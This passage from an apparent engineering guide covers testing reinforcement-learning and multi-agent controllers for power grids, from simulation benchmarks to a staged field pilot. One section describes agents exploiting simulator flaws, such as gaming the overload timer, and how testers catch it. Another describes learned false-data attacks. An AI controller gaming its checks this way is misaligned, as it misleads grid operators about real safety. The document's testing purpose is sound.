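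The 2022 winner, helped by a conventional optimizer, did much better on 118 substations. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, its developers Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) report 82% survival, against 75% for the optimizer alone. They also report 60% lower costs for redispatching (changing the planned output of generators). The competition's scenarios lasted a week, not a month, so the 82% is not directly comparable with the 29%.

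### The 2022 winner in an operator's workflow

Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested their agent in two settings that resemble a control room's normal work, the first of which was planning for the next day. They split 52 simulated weeks into days, removed the 118 days without congestion, turned off the simulated attacks and let the agent write a plan for each remaining day. A single parameter controlled how strongly the agent preferred switching over redispatching.

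Redispatching alone left 0.68% of the original congestion, while switching alone left 5.2%. An even mix left 0.39%, with about a fifth as much redispatching as the first approach and 57% as much switching as the second. This result is more useful than a survival score because planners can use it to weigh two things they understand, the equipment wear from switching and the money spent on redispatching.

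Switching plans for the next day rely on a forecast, so they were also tested on days when wind output differed from it. One test raised or lowered all wind output by 10%. Another raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made overloads far worse, in some cases badly enough to threaten the grid. An average would hide these cases, which matter most to an operator. A planner could test every proposed action on several alternative forecasts and discard those that do serious harm in any of them.

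In the second setting, the agent gave real-time advice. When a line approached its limit, the agent searched for remedies and produced a ranked list in under three seconds, from which a person would choose. That is fast enough for congestion, where operators usually have minutes to hours to respond. Fuxjäger and colleagues demonstrated this with a prototype on a simulated grid, but they did not show that operators make better decisions with it.

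### Several agents on one grid

The winner above was a single agent. De Mol and colleagues tested a cooperative design, in which an agent for each region proposes a change and a coordinator picks one of the proposals. They ran it on a simulated 14-bus grid, with and without an opponent that disconnected one of four lines for four hours at a time. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 8,064.

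| Controller | No outages | With outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,528 | 350 |
| One trained agent | 6,744 | 517 |
| Greedy search | 7,717 | 622 |
| Trained regional agents, rule-based coordinator | 1,534 | Not run |
| Greedy regional agents, trained coordinator | 7,854 | 924 |
| Trained regional agents, trained coordinator | 7,511 | 1,122 |

The trained regional agents' performance depended on how they were coordinated. With a fixed rule that gave priority to the most overloaded area, they did no better than doing nothing. With a trained coordinator, they lasted longer than the single agent in both settings. But the best result with outages was still only about four days out of 28, which falls far short of the N-1 criterion, and results varied greatly between scenarios. Some of the blackouts may have been unavoidable, because the agents could not change generation and switching alone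 may not be enough to prevent them.

Fabrizio and colleagues divided the work more finely, with 20 agents that are each responsible for one line and a manager that decides which of them acts. This system kept the grid running for 6,114 steps on average, against 647 for doing nothing, though on only ten test scenarios. A shared neural network gives each agent information about its line's surroundings. Without it, survival fell to 785 steps, so agents that knew only about their own line did little better than doing nothing. The manager still needs data from the whole grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* points out that in most multi-agent designs every agent observes the whole grid, which weakens one of the main arguments for distributing control.

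In both studies, only one agent acts at a time because the simulator allows only one substation to change per step. This limit prevents several of the dangers a multi-agent test should look for, including conflicting commands, many devices reacting the same way and group oscillation. A utility that plans to have agents act in parallel should raise the limit in the simulator and repeat the tests.

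Running a controller on a grid it wasn't trained on is a harder test than running it on new days from the same grid. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so it can't run on a grid with one more line, and utilities often add and remove lines. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a controller, trained on a 14-bus grid, that ran without retraining on a large grid from the 2021 competition and survived all 200 steps. A version without the hierarchy or the safety filter also survived all 200, with a highest line loading of 88%, compared with 87% for the full controller. Two hundred steps is less than 17 hours, so the test was too easy to show whether the new design helped.

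### Injecting faults

Grid2Op can schedule maintenance, disconnect lines without warning, and run an opponent that chooses which line to attack. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini et al.) argues that random attacks are not enough and that testers should check the failure of every component, one at a time. On the 118-substation grid, which has 186 lines, checking just the line outages at each of the 2,016 steps in a week takes about 375,000 power-flow calculations.

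Those faults affect the grid itself, while others affect only what an agent knows about it. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic, has built a test protocol that covers both. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, along with software that simulates cyberattacks and failures. The indicators also cover people, including their workload and trust in the system. In *AINETUS*, Bessa, the project's coordinator, lists another component, intended to predict when an agent is about to fail, which could give staff time to take over.

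Three members of the project worked out how to measure the effect of bad data. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, distinguish robustness, which is how well an agent keeps performing under a disturbance, from resilience, which is how well it recovers. They run the same episode with and without false data and calculate the reward lost,

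$$\Delta R = \sum_k R_k^{u} - \sum_k R_k^{p}$$

where $R_k^{u}$ is the reward in step $k$ with correct data and $R_k^{p}$ is the reward with false data. They also count how many decisions change, how different the new decisions are, and how long the grid survives. For resilience, they measure the time from the start of a disturbance to the lowest reward, and from there to the recovery. In one example, performance declined for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (9 hours).

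They tried three sources of false data on a single trained agent with 14 buses:

- A random program imitates ordinary failures. It sets a measurement to zero or multiplies it by a random error, for half an hour on average.
- A second program shifts the measurements at every step, by up to 10%, in the direction that makes the agent's best action look least attractive. They chose 10% because conventional data checks may miss errors below that size.
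- A third program uses reinforcement learning to discover when to attack and which measurements to change. It can also replace a value with zero or a very large number.

The agent coped with the first two, mostly keeping more than 90% of its normal survival time and reward. Under the third, survival, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal. The agent had seemed sturdy under random errors, so a test without a deliberate attacker would have missed this weakness. Some of the attacker's values would be easy to catch, since a sudden zero on a busy line is implausible, so the test should be repeated with the utility's own data checks in place.

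Their results also show that a resilience score can be misleading when read alone. The learned attacker caused the fewest separate declines in performance per 1,000 steps, probably because the grid often blacked out before another decline could occur. Tjhay and colleagues have not yet set pass marks for their measures, so a utility has to derive them from its own requirements. When testing a multi-agent controller, the utility should also corrupt the messages between agents and make one agent deliberately send false data.

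### Comparing two controllers

Suppose a new controller fails in 6 of 200 scenarios and the old one in 12 of another 200. The failure rates are 3% and 6%, so the new controller seems twice as good. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

and the 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 times this, or about −1 to 7 percentage points. The new controller could be much better, or slightly worse. With the same failure rates, it would take about 365 scenarios for each controller before the interval excluded zero.

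Running both controllers on the same 200 scenarios gives a more precise comparison than using separate sets, where one controller may by chance get more of the scenarios that are hard for any controller. On a shared set, the difference in failure rates depends only on the scenarios where one controller fails and the other survives. Suppose both fail in the same 6 scenarios, and the old one also fails in 6 that the new one survives. The difference is still 3 percentage points, but the confidence interval narrows to about 0.6 to 5.4. If the controllers were equally good, each of the 6 scenarios where they differ would be equally likely to favor either one, and all 6 would favor the same controller only about 3% of the time.

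With so few failures, a few scenarios can change how strong the evidence is. If the old controller alone had failed in seven scenarios and the new one alone in one, the difference would still be 3 percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Grid2Op's *Environment* explains how to fix the scenario number and the random seed so that two controllers face the same conditions. Even if a controller had no failures in 200 independent scenarios, the 3/n rule would still allow a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

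### When agents exploit the simulator

Reinforcement learning finds whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. One possible weakness is in how the simulator balances supply and demand. A power-flow solver usually makes one or more generators cover any mismatch. Versions of Grid2Op before 1.11.0 did not check whether these generators could change their output fast enough, and in later versions the check is optional and off by default. The risk that agents exploit this is greatest when testers leave all the balancing to the solver.

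In a hypothetical case, the balancing generator can change its output by at most 15 MW in five minutes. An agent reduces the load on a line by cutting wind output by 60 MW, and the solver immediately raises the generator's output by 60 MW. The simulated grid keeps running, but on a real grid the frequency would fall. A short script can catch this by comparing the change in each generator's output between steps with its physical limit. The script should be separate from the simulator so that they don't share the same mistake.

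An agent could also exploit the overload timer, which counts only consecutive steps. It could overload a line for two steps, bring it just under the limit for one, and repeat this for hours. The agent would have a perfect survival score, but a real line would overheat. Recording the total time and size of overloads alongside survival would expose this. Penalizing overloads in training may not be enough to prevent it. When Marchesini and colleagues gave an agent explicit limits on overloads and loss of supply on the 14-bus grid, it often broke them and also controlled the grid poorly.

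Testers can look for unsuspected flaws in the simulator by replaying the agent's commands in a different solver. If a plan works in only one solver, an engineer should find out why. Testers can also correct a suspected flaw and run the same agent again without retraining it. A sharp fall in its score would suggest that it relied on the flaw. Testers should review the episodes with the best scores as closely as the failures.

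### What formal verification can prove

A simulation covers only the cases that someone runs. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a chosen range, for example that an agent never requests more than 350 kilovars at any voltage between 0.85 and 1.05 per unit. This is possible because many neural networks consist of simple units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Here is an invented agent with two such units, where $V$ is the voltage and $Q$ the reactive power in kilovars:

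$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.95 - V), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.90 - V), \quad Q = 4000\,h_1 - 2000\,h_2$$

A quick method bounds each unit separately. In the chosen range, $h_1$ is at most 0.10 and $h_2$ is at least 0, so $Q$ is at most 400. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that $Q$ stays within the limit of 350. An exact method accounts for which units are active together. When the voltage is above 0.95 per unit, neither is active and $Q$ is 0. Between 0.90 and 0.95, only the first is active and $Q$ is at most 200. Below 0.90, both are active and $Q$ reaches its maximum of 300 at 0.85. The limit therefore holds at every voltage in the range.

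A network with $n$ units can have $2^n$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$ for only 50 units. Good solvers rule out most of them without checking each one, but exact proofs are practical mainly for networks with hundreds or a few thousand units. In 2021, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis verified networks that classify grid conditions as safe or unsafe, on test grids of up to 162 buses. Those networks classify a single state at a time. Proving that a controller keeps a grid safe over many steps is much harder, because the proof also has to include the grid's physics and everything the controller might do next.

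A proof about one agent also may not hold for the group. Three agents that each stay below 300 kilovars could still total nearly 900, above the 400 that the circuit in the earlier example can take at once. The team would have to prove a lower limit for each agent, such as 133 kilovars, or enforce the 400-kilovar limit outside the agents.

Restricting the available actions is often easier than verifying the neural network that chooses among them. De Mol and colleagues allowed only layouts in which each busbar has either no lines or at least two, except at a few substations that stay in their original layout. Losing one line then can't cut off a load or generator at a reconfigured substation, however large the neural network is. The restriction reduced the choices on the 14-bus grid from 178 to 73. It does not prevent the remaining lines from overloading, and it can remove useful options. Zetto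 and colleagues got faster and more stable training when they kept a wider set of actions.

### From the simulated grid to the real one

In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini and colleagues list several ways the simulator is still too simple. Its demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic. It lets an agent connect any element to either busbar, which real substations often don't allow. It leaves overloaded lines running until they trip, whereas operators do all they can to prevent overheating. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid than in their tests, partly because operators would reject some switching that brings little benefit.

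Before connecting the agents to the grid, a utility can measure part of the gap between the simulator and its real network. It can run the simulator on recorded days, including the switching that staff did, and compare the calculated line flows with the measured ones. If the simulator shows a line at 91% of its limit when the real loading was 95%, an agent that waits for the simulator to show 95% would act too late. The team could correct the model or make the agent act earlier, and then repeat the tests. Recorded days can't show how the grid would have responded to commands that nobody gave, so the simulator's results remain least certain for the agents' most unusual actions.

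## Testing with communication networks and real equipment

Most grid simulations give every agent correct measurements immediately. On a real network, some messages arrive late or not at all, and agents that worked well together on fresh data can start to work against each other. A utility can test for this problem with co-simulation, in which linked simulators of the grid, the communication network and the controllers run in step. The utility can then connect real controllers and power equipment to a simulated grid.

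A single round of delay is enough to upset the three agents from the earlier oscillation example, which together correct $Nk = 1.5$ times the voltage error and settle quickly on fresh data. If each correction relies on the reading from the round before, the error follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - Nk\,x_{t-1}$$

With one round of delay, the same agents on the same grid no longer settle. Starting from a dip that has already lasted one round, the error goes from 0.04 to −0.02, −0.08, −0.05, 0.07 and 0.145. $Nk$ had to stay below 2 on fresh data but has to stay below 1 with this delay, so even two agents would never settle at this gain.

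### How much delay a group can tolerate

For simple consensus algorithms, engineers can calculate the longest tolerable delay. The standard result comes from Olfati-Saber and Murray's *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), and Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) restate it in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent $i$ holds a value $x_i$, such as its estimate of the average voltage, and continuously moves it towards the values of its neighbours, meaning the agents it exchanges messages with. If every message takes the same time $\tau$, the rule is

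$$\dot{x}_i(t) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \left[x_j(t-\tau) - x_i(t-\tau)\right]$$

where $N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours. The agent compares its neighbours' old values with its own value from the same moment.

The delay limit depends on the Laplacian, a matrix that records which agents exchange messages. Its diagonal holds each agent's number of neighbours, and every pair of neighbours has a −1. For four agents in a ring it is

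$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0, 2, 2 and 4. Each eigenvalue above zero is the speed at which the agents correct one pattern of disagreement. The largest, 4, belongs to the pattern in which neighbours deviate in opposite directions (+1, −1, +1, −1), since every agent then differs from both of its neighbours. The size $y$ of this pattern follows

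$$\dot{y}(t) = -4\,y(t-\tau)$$

Without delay, the disagreement shrinks quickly. With a delay, the agents go on correcting after it has gone, and overshoot. At the limit they swing back and forth forever, so $y = \cos(\omega t)$. Substituting this into the equation gives $\omega = 4$ and $\omega\tau = \pi/2$, which means that the delay is a quarter of one swing. In general, the agents reach agreement if and only if

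$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{max}}$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For the ring of four the limit is $\pi/8$, or about 0.39 seconds.

This assumes a gain of 1 per second. *On Robustness Analysis of a Dynamic Average Consensus Algorithm to Communication Delay* (2018) includes a gain $\beta$, which makes the delay limit $\pi/(2\beta\lambda_{max})$. Doubling the gain therefore halves the delay limit, to about 0.20 seconds for the ring.

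An engineer can also use the formula to find the gain limit for a given delay. The earlier table of requirements allowed agents to act on data up to 10 seconds old. If three microgrids all exchange messages with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 3, and a constant delay of 10 seconds requires a gain below about 0.05 per second. At a gain of 1 per second, the same microgrids could tolerate a delay of only about half a second, so an age limit for data is incomplete without a limit on the gain.

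The layout of the communication network matters too. The table compares three layouts for ten agents with a gain of 1. The last column shows how long the slowest disagreement takes to fall by 63% when there is no delay.

| Who exchanges messages | Largest eigenvalue | Delay limit | Speed of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent with two neighbours, in a ring | 4 | 0.39 s | 2.6 s |
| One hub with the nine others | 10 | 0.16 s | 1.0 s |
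| Every agent with every other | 10 | 0.16 s | 0.1 s |

Olfati-Saber and colleagues warn against hubs because they make a network more sensitive to delay. A shared message server that passes every reading to every agent makes the network fully connected. Agents agree fastest in this layout, but its sensitivity to delay grows with each agent that joins.

Real delays also vary, and *Average consensus problems in networks of agents with delayed communications* derives a stricter limit for that case. Seuret, Dimarogonas and Johansson treat packet losses and the gaps between samples as delays too. Suppose the agents in the ring send a reading every 0.2 seconds and each reading takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. The newest reading is then between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds old. If the network loses one message, that age reaches 0.5 seconds before the next one arrives, which is over the limit. One gap does little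 harm, but a link that often loses messages could keep the group oscillating.

One way around the limit is for each agent to compare its neighbours' delayed values with its own current value. According to *Stability of continuous-time distributed consensus algorithms*, the agents then agree however long the delay is. However, as Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out, they may not agree on the true average. For example, if three microgrids in a chain start with 0.92 per unit in the middle and 0.94 and 0.96 at the ends, a gain of 1 and a delay of one second would make them settle at about 0.937 instead of the true average of 0.940. Even a very long delay would bring the result down only to 0.935. For this group, a designer might well accept such a small error.

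Many real agents act in rounds rather than continuously. *Consensus in Multi-Agent Systems with Uniform and Nonuniform Communication Delays* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees such agents will reach agreement. For long delays, the largest gain it allows is inversely proportional to the number of rounds of delay.

These results all concern agreement among the agents. Once the agents act on the grid and measure the voltage again, they create a second feedback loop with its own delays, as in the three-agent example. That loop also depends on how quickly the inverters respond, so it is easier to simulate than to solve by hand.

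### Keeping the simulators in step

A co-simulation must keep its simulators' clocks synchronized. Suppose the agent at microgrid A sends a reading at 10.00 seconds of simulated time, and the network simulator calculates that it takes 0.35 seconds to reach the agent at microgrid B. B must receive it at 10.35 seconds and respond, and the grid simulator must include B's command in its next step. Without synchronization, a fast grid simulator might already have reached 11 seconds and passed the time when the command should take effect.

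HELICS, the Hierarchical Engine for Large-scale Infrastructure Co-Simulation, prevents this with a system of requests and grants, which its *Timing Configuration* explains. Each simulator requests the next time it needs to run, then waits. HELICS grants a time only when it can guarantee that no simulator will later have to return to an earlier time. The simulator then reads its new inputs, calculates its state up to the granted time, publishes the results and makes its next request.

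A simulator with a fixed step, such as a grid model, requests the current time plus one step. A controller that only responds to new data can request the end time of the whole simulation, and HELICS grants it an earlier time when data arrives. Testers can set a minimum time between grants to represent the time a controller needs to calculate and send a command. Without this minimum, the simulated controller responds instantly and performs better than a real one could.

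The order in which simulators run at the same moment can also distort a test. In an example from HELICS, a program that records the grid simulator's results every millisecond stores the values from the step before. A one-millisecond error rarely matters, but with a step of several seconds the same mistake could hide a delay or suggest one that doesn't exist. A setting that makes one simulator run last at each moment avoids the problem.

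### The Citadels controllers on slow links

The Citadels project, which developed the Chattanooga microgrid controllers, used HELICS to test how distributed controllers perform over a poor communication network. Schneider and colleagues describe a Washington State University set-up in which the open-source distribution-grid simulator GridLAB-D calculated voltages and power flows, ns-3 simulated the communication links, and separate Python programs acted as the controllers.

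The first tests used a standard 123-bus model of a distribution grid, divided into four areas with one controller each. The controllers adjusted the inverters to reduce the energy lost as heat in the lines. Each controller treats the area upstream of its own as a voltage source and the areas downstream as constant loads, and calculates the best settings for its own inverters. It then sends the resulting boundary voltage downstream and the power flow upstream, and all four controllers repeat the calculation with their neighbours' new values.

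After five rounds of messages, the losses fell from 53.3 to about 26.5 kilowatts. A central controller with data from the whole grid did almost as well. The true saving is probably slightly smaller, because both results came from an approximate grid model. A more exact solver found that the lowest achievable losses were 27.2 kilowatts. When the four controllers corrected their calculations with voltages and flows from GridLAB-D, their losses were also 27.2 kilowatts.

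The researchers then slowed every link to 3, 2 or 1 kilobits per second (kbps), far slower than an ordinary internet connection. At 1 kbps, a 100-byte message takes 0.8 seconds to cross one link. They tried two layouts: one linked neighbouring controllers directly, and the other put all controllers and devices on a single loop, where a message might have to cross many links.

In the most instructive failure, a controller that received nothing from its neighbours falsely detected convergence and sent settings to its inverters too early. The controller resumed calculating when the late data arrived. Commands to different inverters in the same area also arrived at different times, so the area temporarily ran on a mixture of old and new settings.

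Even in the worst of these cases, losses were lower than when the controllers did not communicate. Delays did not affect the quality of the final settings, although extreme delays could prevent the controllers from settling. This is reassuring for losses, where a poor setting wastes a little energy for a few seconds, but acting early on incomplete data could do real damage in voltage control or switching. It would be safer for a controller to declare agreement only after receiving a recent message from every neighbour, and to use its fallback if any neighbour sends none.

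### Voltage support on the utility's own model

The team next simulated the Chattanooga voltage-support algorithm on a model of the utility's network. They held one substation's supply voltage at 0.96 per unit and, for one second, opened a switch so that the low voltage spread to a neighbouring circuit. Agents there measured the voltage. A battery at one microgrid could supply up to about 2.4 megavars of reactive power. The agents worked in steps of 0.1 seconds.

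In every case, the agents detected the dip, raised the voltage and recognized the return to normal. But when the team cut the links from 100 gigabits per second to 750 kbps, the delays affected the correction. The agents made their decision only 10 milliseconds after sending their measurements. In that time, a 750-kbps link carries about 940 bytes, and a message from one agent to another had to cross two links through the control centre. The controllers on the 123-bus grid had no such deadline, which is why they managed with 1 kbps.

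Schneider and colleagues conclude that the effect of delay depends strongly on how the software handles gaps in its data, and this version had few checks for missing data. They suggest waiting for late messages up to a maximum time, reusing old data up to a maximum age, and defining what to do when data is missing. They expect the algorithm to work at speeds much lower than 750 kbps with such changes.

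Another case exposed a weakness in the protection against false data. The team added a second microgrid with its own inverter and voltage reading. The reading was correct but much higher than the others, so the algorithm rejected it. When the team doubled the reading's weight, the algorithm accepted it. This brought the average closer to normal, and the agents supplied less reactive power. A filter that excludes faulty or hostile agents can therefore also exclude an accurate one in an unusual place, so testers should check whether it accepts false readings and whether it rejects correct ones.

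Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which wrote the algorithm, simulated agents sending false data but did not model the communication network in detail. The Washington State University simulations included the network but no agents sending false data. A utility should simulate both together, because a slow network makes it harder to tell a false reading from an old one.

### Cross-checking the models

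All these results depend on the grid model. The Citadels team took the Chattanooga utility's own model of six distribution circuits, with about 4,500 nodes, and converted it in several steps from the utility's planning software, CYME, to GridLAB-D. The voltages in the two versions differed by less than 0.009%. Schneider and colleagues note that errors usually grow on long or heavily loaded circuits, where small rounding differences accumulate.

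The team then checked whether linking the simulators changed the results. They ran several tests, such as disconnecting a battery or separating a microgrid from the main grid, both in GridLAB-D alone and in the full co-simulation. The differences were small and came mostly from timing. The project also compared its co-simulation, dynamic and hardware models in steady state, and set rules for simplifying them. For example, a node with a battery or generator that the agents control could not be merged into another node.

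These checks show that the models agree with one another. They can't reveal an error in the utility's original data, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, because every converted model contains it. Comparing the model with field measurements is the only way to find such errors.

### Controller and power hardware-in-the-loop tests

*A Multi-Site Networked Hardware-in-the-Loop Platform* argues that simulation alone isn't enough to validate distributed controls before deployment, because these controls are complex and interact with older central systems. The next step is a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connects real controllers or power equipment to a simulated grid in real time.

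In a controller hardware-in-the-loop test, the agents run on the computers that the utility would install in the field. A real-time simulator sends them measurements and receives their commands. Only signals pass between the simulator and the computers, so a wrong command can't damage anything. Such a test can reveal that a processor is too slow, that two devices use opposite sign conventions for reactive power, or that a program stops after a lost connection.

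A power hardware-in-the-loop test adds real inverters, batteries or generators:

1. The simulator calculates the voltage at the point where the device would connect.
2. A controllable power supply reproduces that voltage, and the device responds to it with real current.
3. Sensors measure the current and send it back to the simulator, which adds it to the simulated grid.

The delay from measuring and amplifying signals can make the test equipment's feedback loop unstable on its own. If a test shows an oscillation, engineers first have to rule out the test equipment as the cause.

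Experiments by Sandia National Laboratories for the Citadels project show the value of testing with real power equipment. The researchers connected a commercial 3-kilovolt-ampere (kVA) solar inverter to a power supply through coils of increasing size, which imitate an increasingly weak grid. Many computer models of such inverters become unstable in these conditions. The real inverter stayed stable, but with the largest coil it made two attempts to connect, with visible voltage spikes, before it succeeded. The models therefore underestimated the inverter's stability, but it would also have been wrong to design an agent on the assumption that the inverter would connect smoothly and immediately.

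Few places have several microgrids close enough together to test multi-agent controllers, and a utility can't cause faults or blackouts for its customers as an experiment. Oak Ridge National Laboratory therefore built a test site called COMMANDER with three small microgrids. Each has its own controller, two inverters, an engine-driven generator, a load and two reclosers, with a total capacity of about 100 kilowatts. A grid simulator can expose the microgrids to high or low voltage. The site is closer to a real multi-agent deployment than most laboratory tests are, and the Citadels project ran its consensus software there.

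### Voltage tests with real inverters

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory has published two detailed tests of coordinated voltage control. In both, a central coordinator guided local controllers, so the tests are evidence about coordination but not about agents that operate without a central coordinator. *Performance Evaluation of Distributed Energy Resources Management System via Advanced Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Wang, Blonsky and colleagues, 2020) used a model of a circuit in Colorado. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of an Advanced Distributed Energy Resource Management Algorithm* (Wang, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) used a model of one in Hawaii.

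| | Colorado circuit | Hawaii circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model | About 4,000 nodes, 11 MW peak load | 1,827 nodes, 3 MW peak load |
| Controllers | Coordinator and two local controllers on real hardware, 160 simulated local controllers | One program on a computer |
| Real power equipment | Four solar inverters, a battery inverter, an electric car | Five solar inverters |
| Period simulated | One hour around midday | Two hours before midday |
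| Upper voltage limit | 1.038 per unit | 1.03 per unit |
| Result | All 163 monitored voltages within limits in under 10 minutes | Highest voltage within 0.0016 per unit of the limit |

In the Colorado test, solar power had pushed voltages above the limit. The coordinator calculated every three seconds how strongly each customer's power affected the excess, and the local controllers used this to choose settings for their own devices. The solar inverters absorbed reactive power and in some cases reduced their output, while the battery and the car charged. A response time of under ten minutes is quick enough for a slow midday voltage rise, but it would be far too slow for a cascade like the one in Spain, where plants disconnected within about 78 seconds.

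The real and simulated local controllers behaved slightly differently, although both worked. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the time steps until the algorithm converged, and they left the effect of delays to future work. The Colorado test therefore shows that the controllers can work on a well-tuned laboratory network, but not how much delay they can tolerate.

In the Hawaii test, the controller kept the voltage close to its target, but 4.23% of the available solar energy went unused as a result. The circuit was an easy test because the highest and lowest voltages differed by less than 0.02 per unit even without control. The controller sent new settings only every ten seconds so that the inverters could settle between updates.

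Much of the work went into the equipment. The inverters could go into standby if they received no initial command, and the resulting timeout would end the test. Wang and colleagues therefore sent them realistic starting values and reduced their power to zero before disconnecting them. Field software will need similar precautions after an outage, when many inverters start at once.

The real inverters were also much smaller than the plants they represented. At one connection point, a single 3-kVA inverter represented 93.9 kVA of solar capacity, so the researchers multiplied its measured output by about 31. This assumes that 31 inverters would fluctuate in unison, which real ones seldom do. The researchers also filtered out rapid changes in the measured power. Both choices are reasonable for testing slow voltage control, but the set-up would be poorly suited to studying the millisecond reactions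 that disconnected solar plants in California.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested a design that relies more on local controllers. *HIL-validation of an Extremum Seeking-based Controller for Advanced DER Management* (2020) describes distributed controllers running on real devices, with solar inverters connected to a simulated utility circuit. The controllers regulated voltage and followed changes in load. Extremum seeking generally works by making small, regular changes to a device's output and checking whether the result improves, so it needs little knowledge of the network.

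### Conditions that laboratories rarely reproduce

Laboratories have few real devices. A test with three microgrids or six inverters can show whether the software works, but not what happens when 2,000 batteries restart together. Simulated copies can stand in for the missing devices, but they all behave alike, while the devices in a real fleet differ in manufacturer, age and software version.

Laboratory networks are also unusually good. In the Colorado test, nearly all the devices shared one local network. In the field, a storm can bring down a power line and the communication cable on the same poles, or a blackout can drain the backup battery of a radio mast. In a co-simulation, grid and network failures are independent unless someone links them, so testers should include scenarios in which one event damages both.

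A one- or two-hour test can't show slow problems either, such as clocks that drift apart, memory that fills up or a security certificate that expires. Leaving the agents running on the test equipment for several weeks would catch some of these at little cost.

Assumptions about equipment can be wrong even when the software works correctly. In the Livermore simulation, a battery could supply up to 1.25 megavars of reactive power. The real battery's maximum was about 1.0, and the utility's operators asked for a limit of 0.5 for the field demonstration.

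## Running a field pilot in stages

A field pilot connects the agents to a live grid with customers. It tests assumptions that a laboratory can't, such as those about how far the voltage moves when a battery responds, but a mistake can cut off someone's supply or injure a line worker. A utility can limit the risk by giving the agents authority in stages and deciding beforehand what evidence each increase requires.

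### The four stages

| Stage | What happens to the agents' decisions | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Software records them and nobody acts on them | Decisions stay within limits on ordinary and difficult days | A decision that would have broken a safety requirement |
| Advisory mode | An operator decides and acts | Operators use the advice routinely, and the grid responds as predicted | Operators ignore the advice or often reject it |
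| Closed loop within narrow limits | Commands reach equipment, with caps on power, location and hours | The response matches the simulation, and the fallback works when staff trigger it | A command beyond a cap, or voltage swings that grow |
| Wider use | The caps rise and more agents join | The group tests succeed again at each new size | Worse results than the old method, or a major change in the grid or market |

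Shadow mode costs little to run and quickly exposes bad data, such as a sensor with the wrong sign. It can't reveal oscillation, because the agents' decisions have no effect on the grid. It can also mislead when agents adapt to the grid's response. Agents like those at Chattanooga, for example, might keep raising their gains until they request all the available power, because their commands don't change the voltage in shadow mode. To prevent this, the team can reset the agents after each decision or send their commands to a simulator that starts from live measurements.

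In advisory mode, an operator can catch bad recommendations, and developers can learn from the reasons for rejecting them. But nobody can approve each command when agents issue several a second. The operator could instead approve a group action for those agents, such as up to 300 kilovars of voltage support for the next 15 minutes.

Advisory mode also produces little evidence if operators rarely follow the advice. By the 3/n rule, the team needs about 300 uses without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. At two recommendations a day, that takes 150 days if operators follow all of them and about four years if they follow one in ten. Operators are also more likely to follow advice they already agree with, so the team should simulate the rejected advice too.

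In the first closed-loop stage, the caps on agents' commands should be tight enough that even the worst permitted command is harmless. They should limit switching frequency as well as power, because an agent could stay within a power cap and still switch a device a hundred times a day. The number of agents also needs a cap, since settings that are stable with three agents can cause oscillations with five. In later stages, raising one cap at a time makes it easier to find the cause of any new problem.

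### Deciding when to stop

Teams should write the stopping rules before the pilot starts. Engineers who have spent years on a project are badly placed to decide mid-test, with visitors watching, whether a fault is serious.

A single command to a device with a safety tag should end the closed-loop stage immediately. For less serious problems, the trigger can depend on how often they occur. If operators normally override 2% of the agents' commands, six or more overrides in a batch of 100 commands would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so six is a reasonable threshold for returning to advisory mode. A team that checks a new batch every week would get a false alarm about once every 15 months, which seems tolerable.

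Going back is possible only if the old method still works. Staff should practise the change during the pilot, including on a busy day.

### The Chattanooga demonstration

The Citadels project tested its agents on 27 and 28 September 2022, mostly in closed loop under tight limits. Beforehand, the team rated each of 12 planned events as low, medium or high for importance, difficulty and risk.

Only one of the microgrids was on the utility's grid, and the others were the laboratory microgrids at Oak Ridge. The one on the grid is at the utility's own operations centre and has 1.3 MW of solar panels, a 1.25 MW battery and a building that usually needs no more than 45 kilovolt-amperes, so few people would have noticed a failure. The table summarizes Schneider and colleagues' results for each event.

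| Group | Event | Location | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady state | 1. Exchange data between all controllers | Both | Worked |
| | 2. Close one recloser and open another | Field | Worked |
| | 3. Track the new grid layout | Field | Worked |
| | 4. Change a recloser's protection settings | Field | Worked after repeated errors |
| | 5. Respect a safety tag | Both | Command blocked, but other devices did not show the tag at first |
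| Event | 6. Add a controller to the group | Both | Worked |
| | 7. Respond to a low frequency by changing mode | Both | Worked |
| | 8. Agree on reactive power and supply it | Both | Worked |
| | 9. Restart a microgrid after a loss of supply | Field | Blocked at first, then worked |
| Failure | 10. Cope with a noisy sensor | Laboratory | Worked on the third run, after changes |
| | 11. Lose the link to one microgrid | Laboratory | The others carried on |
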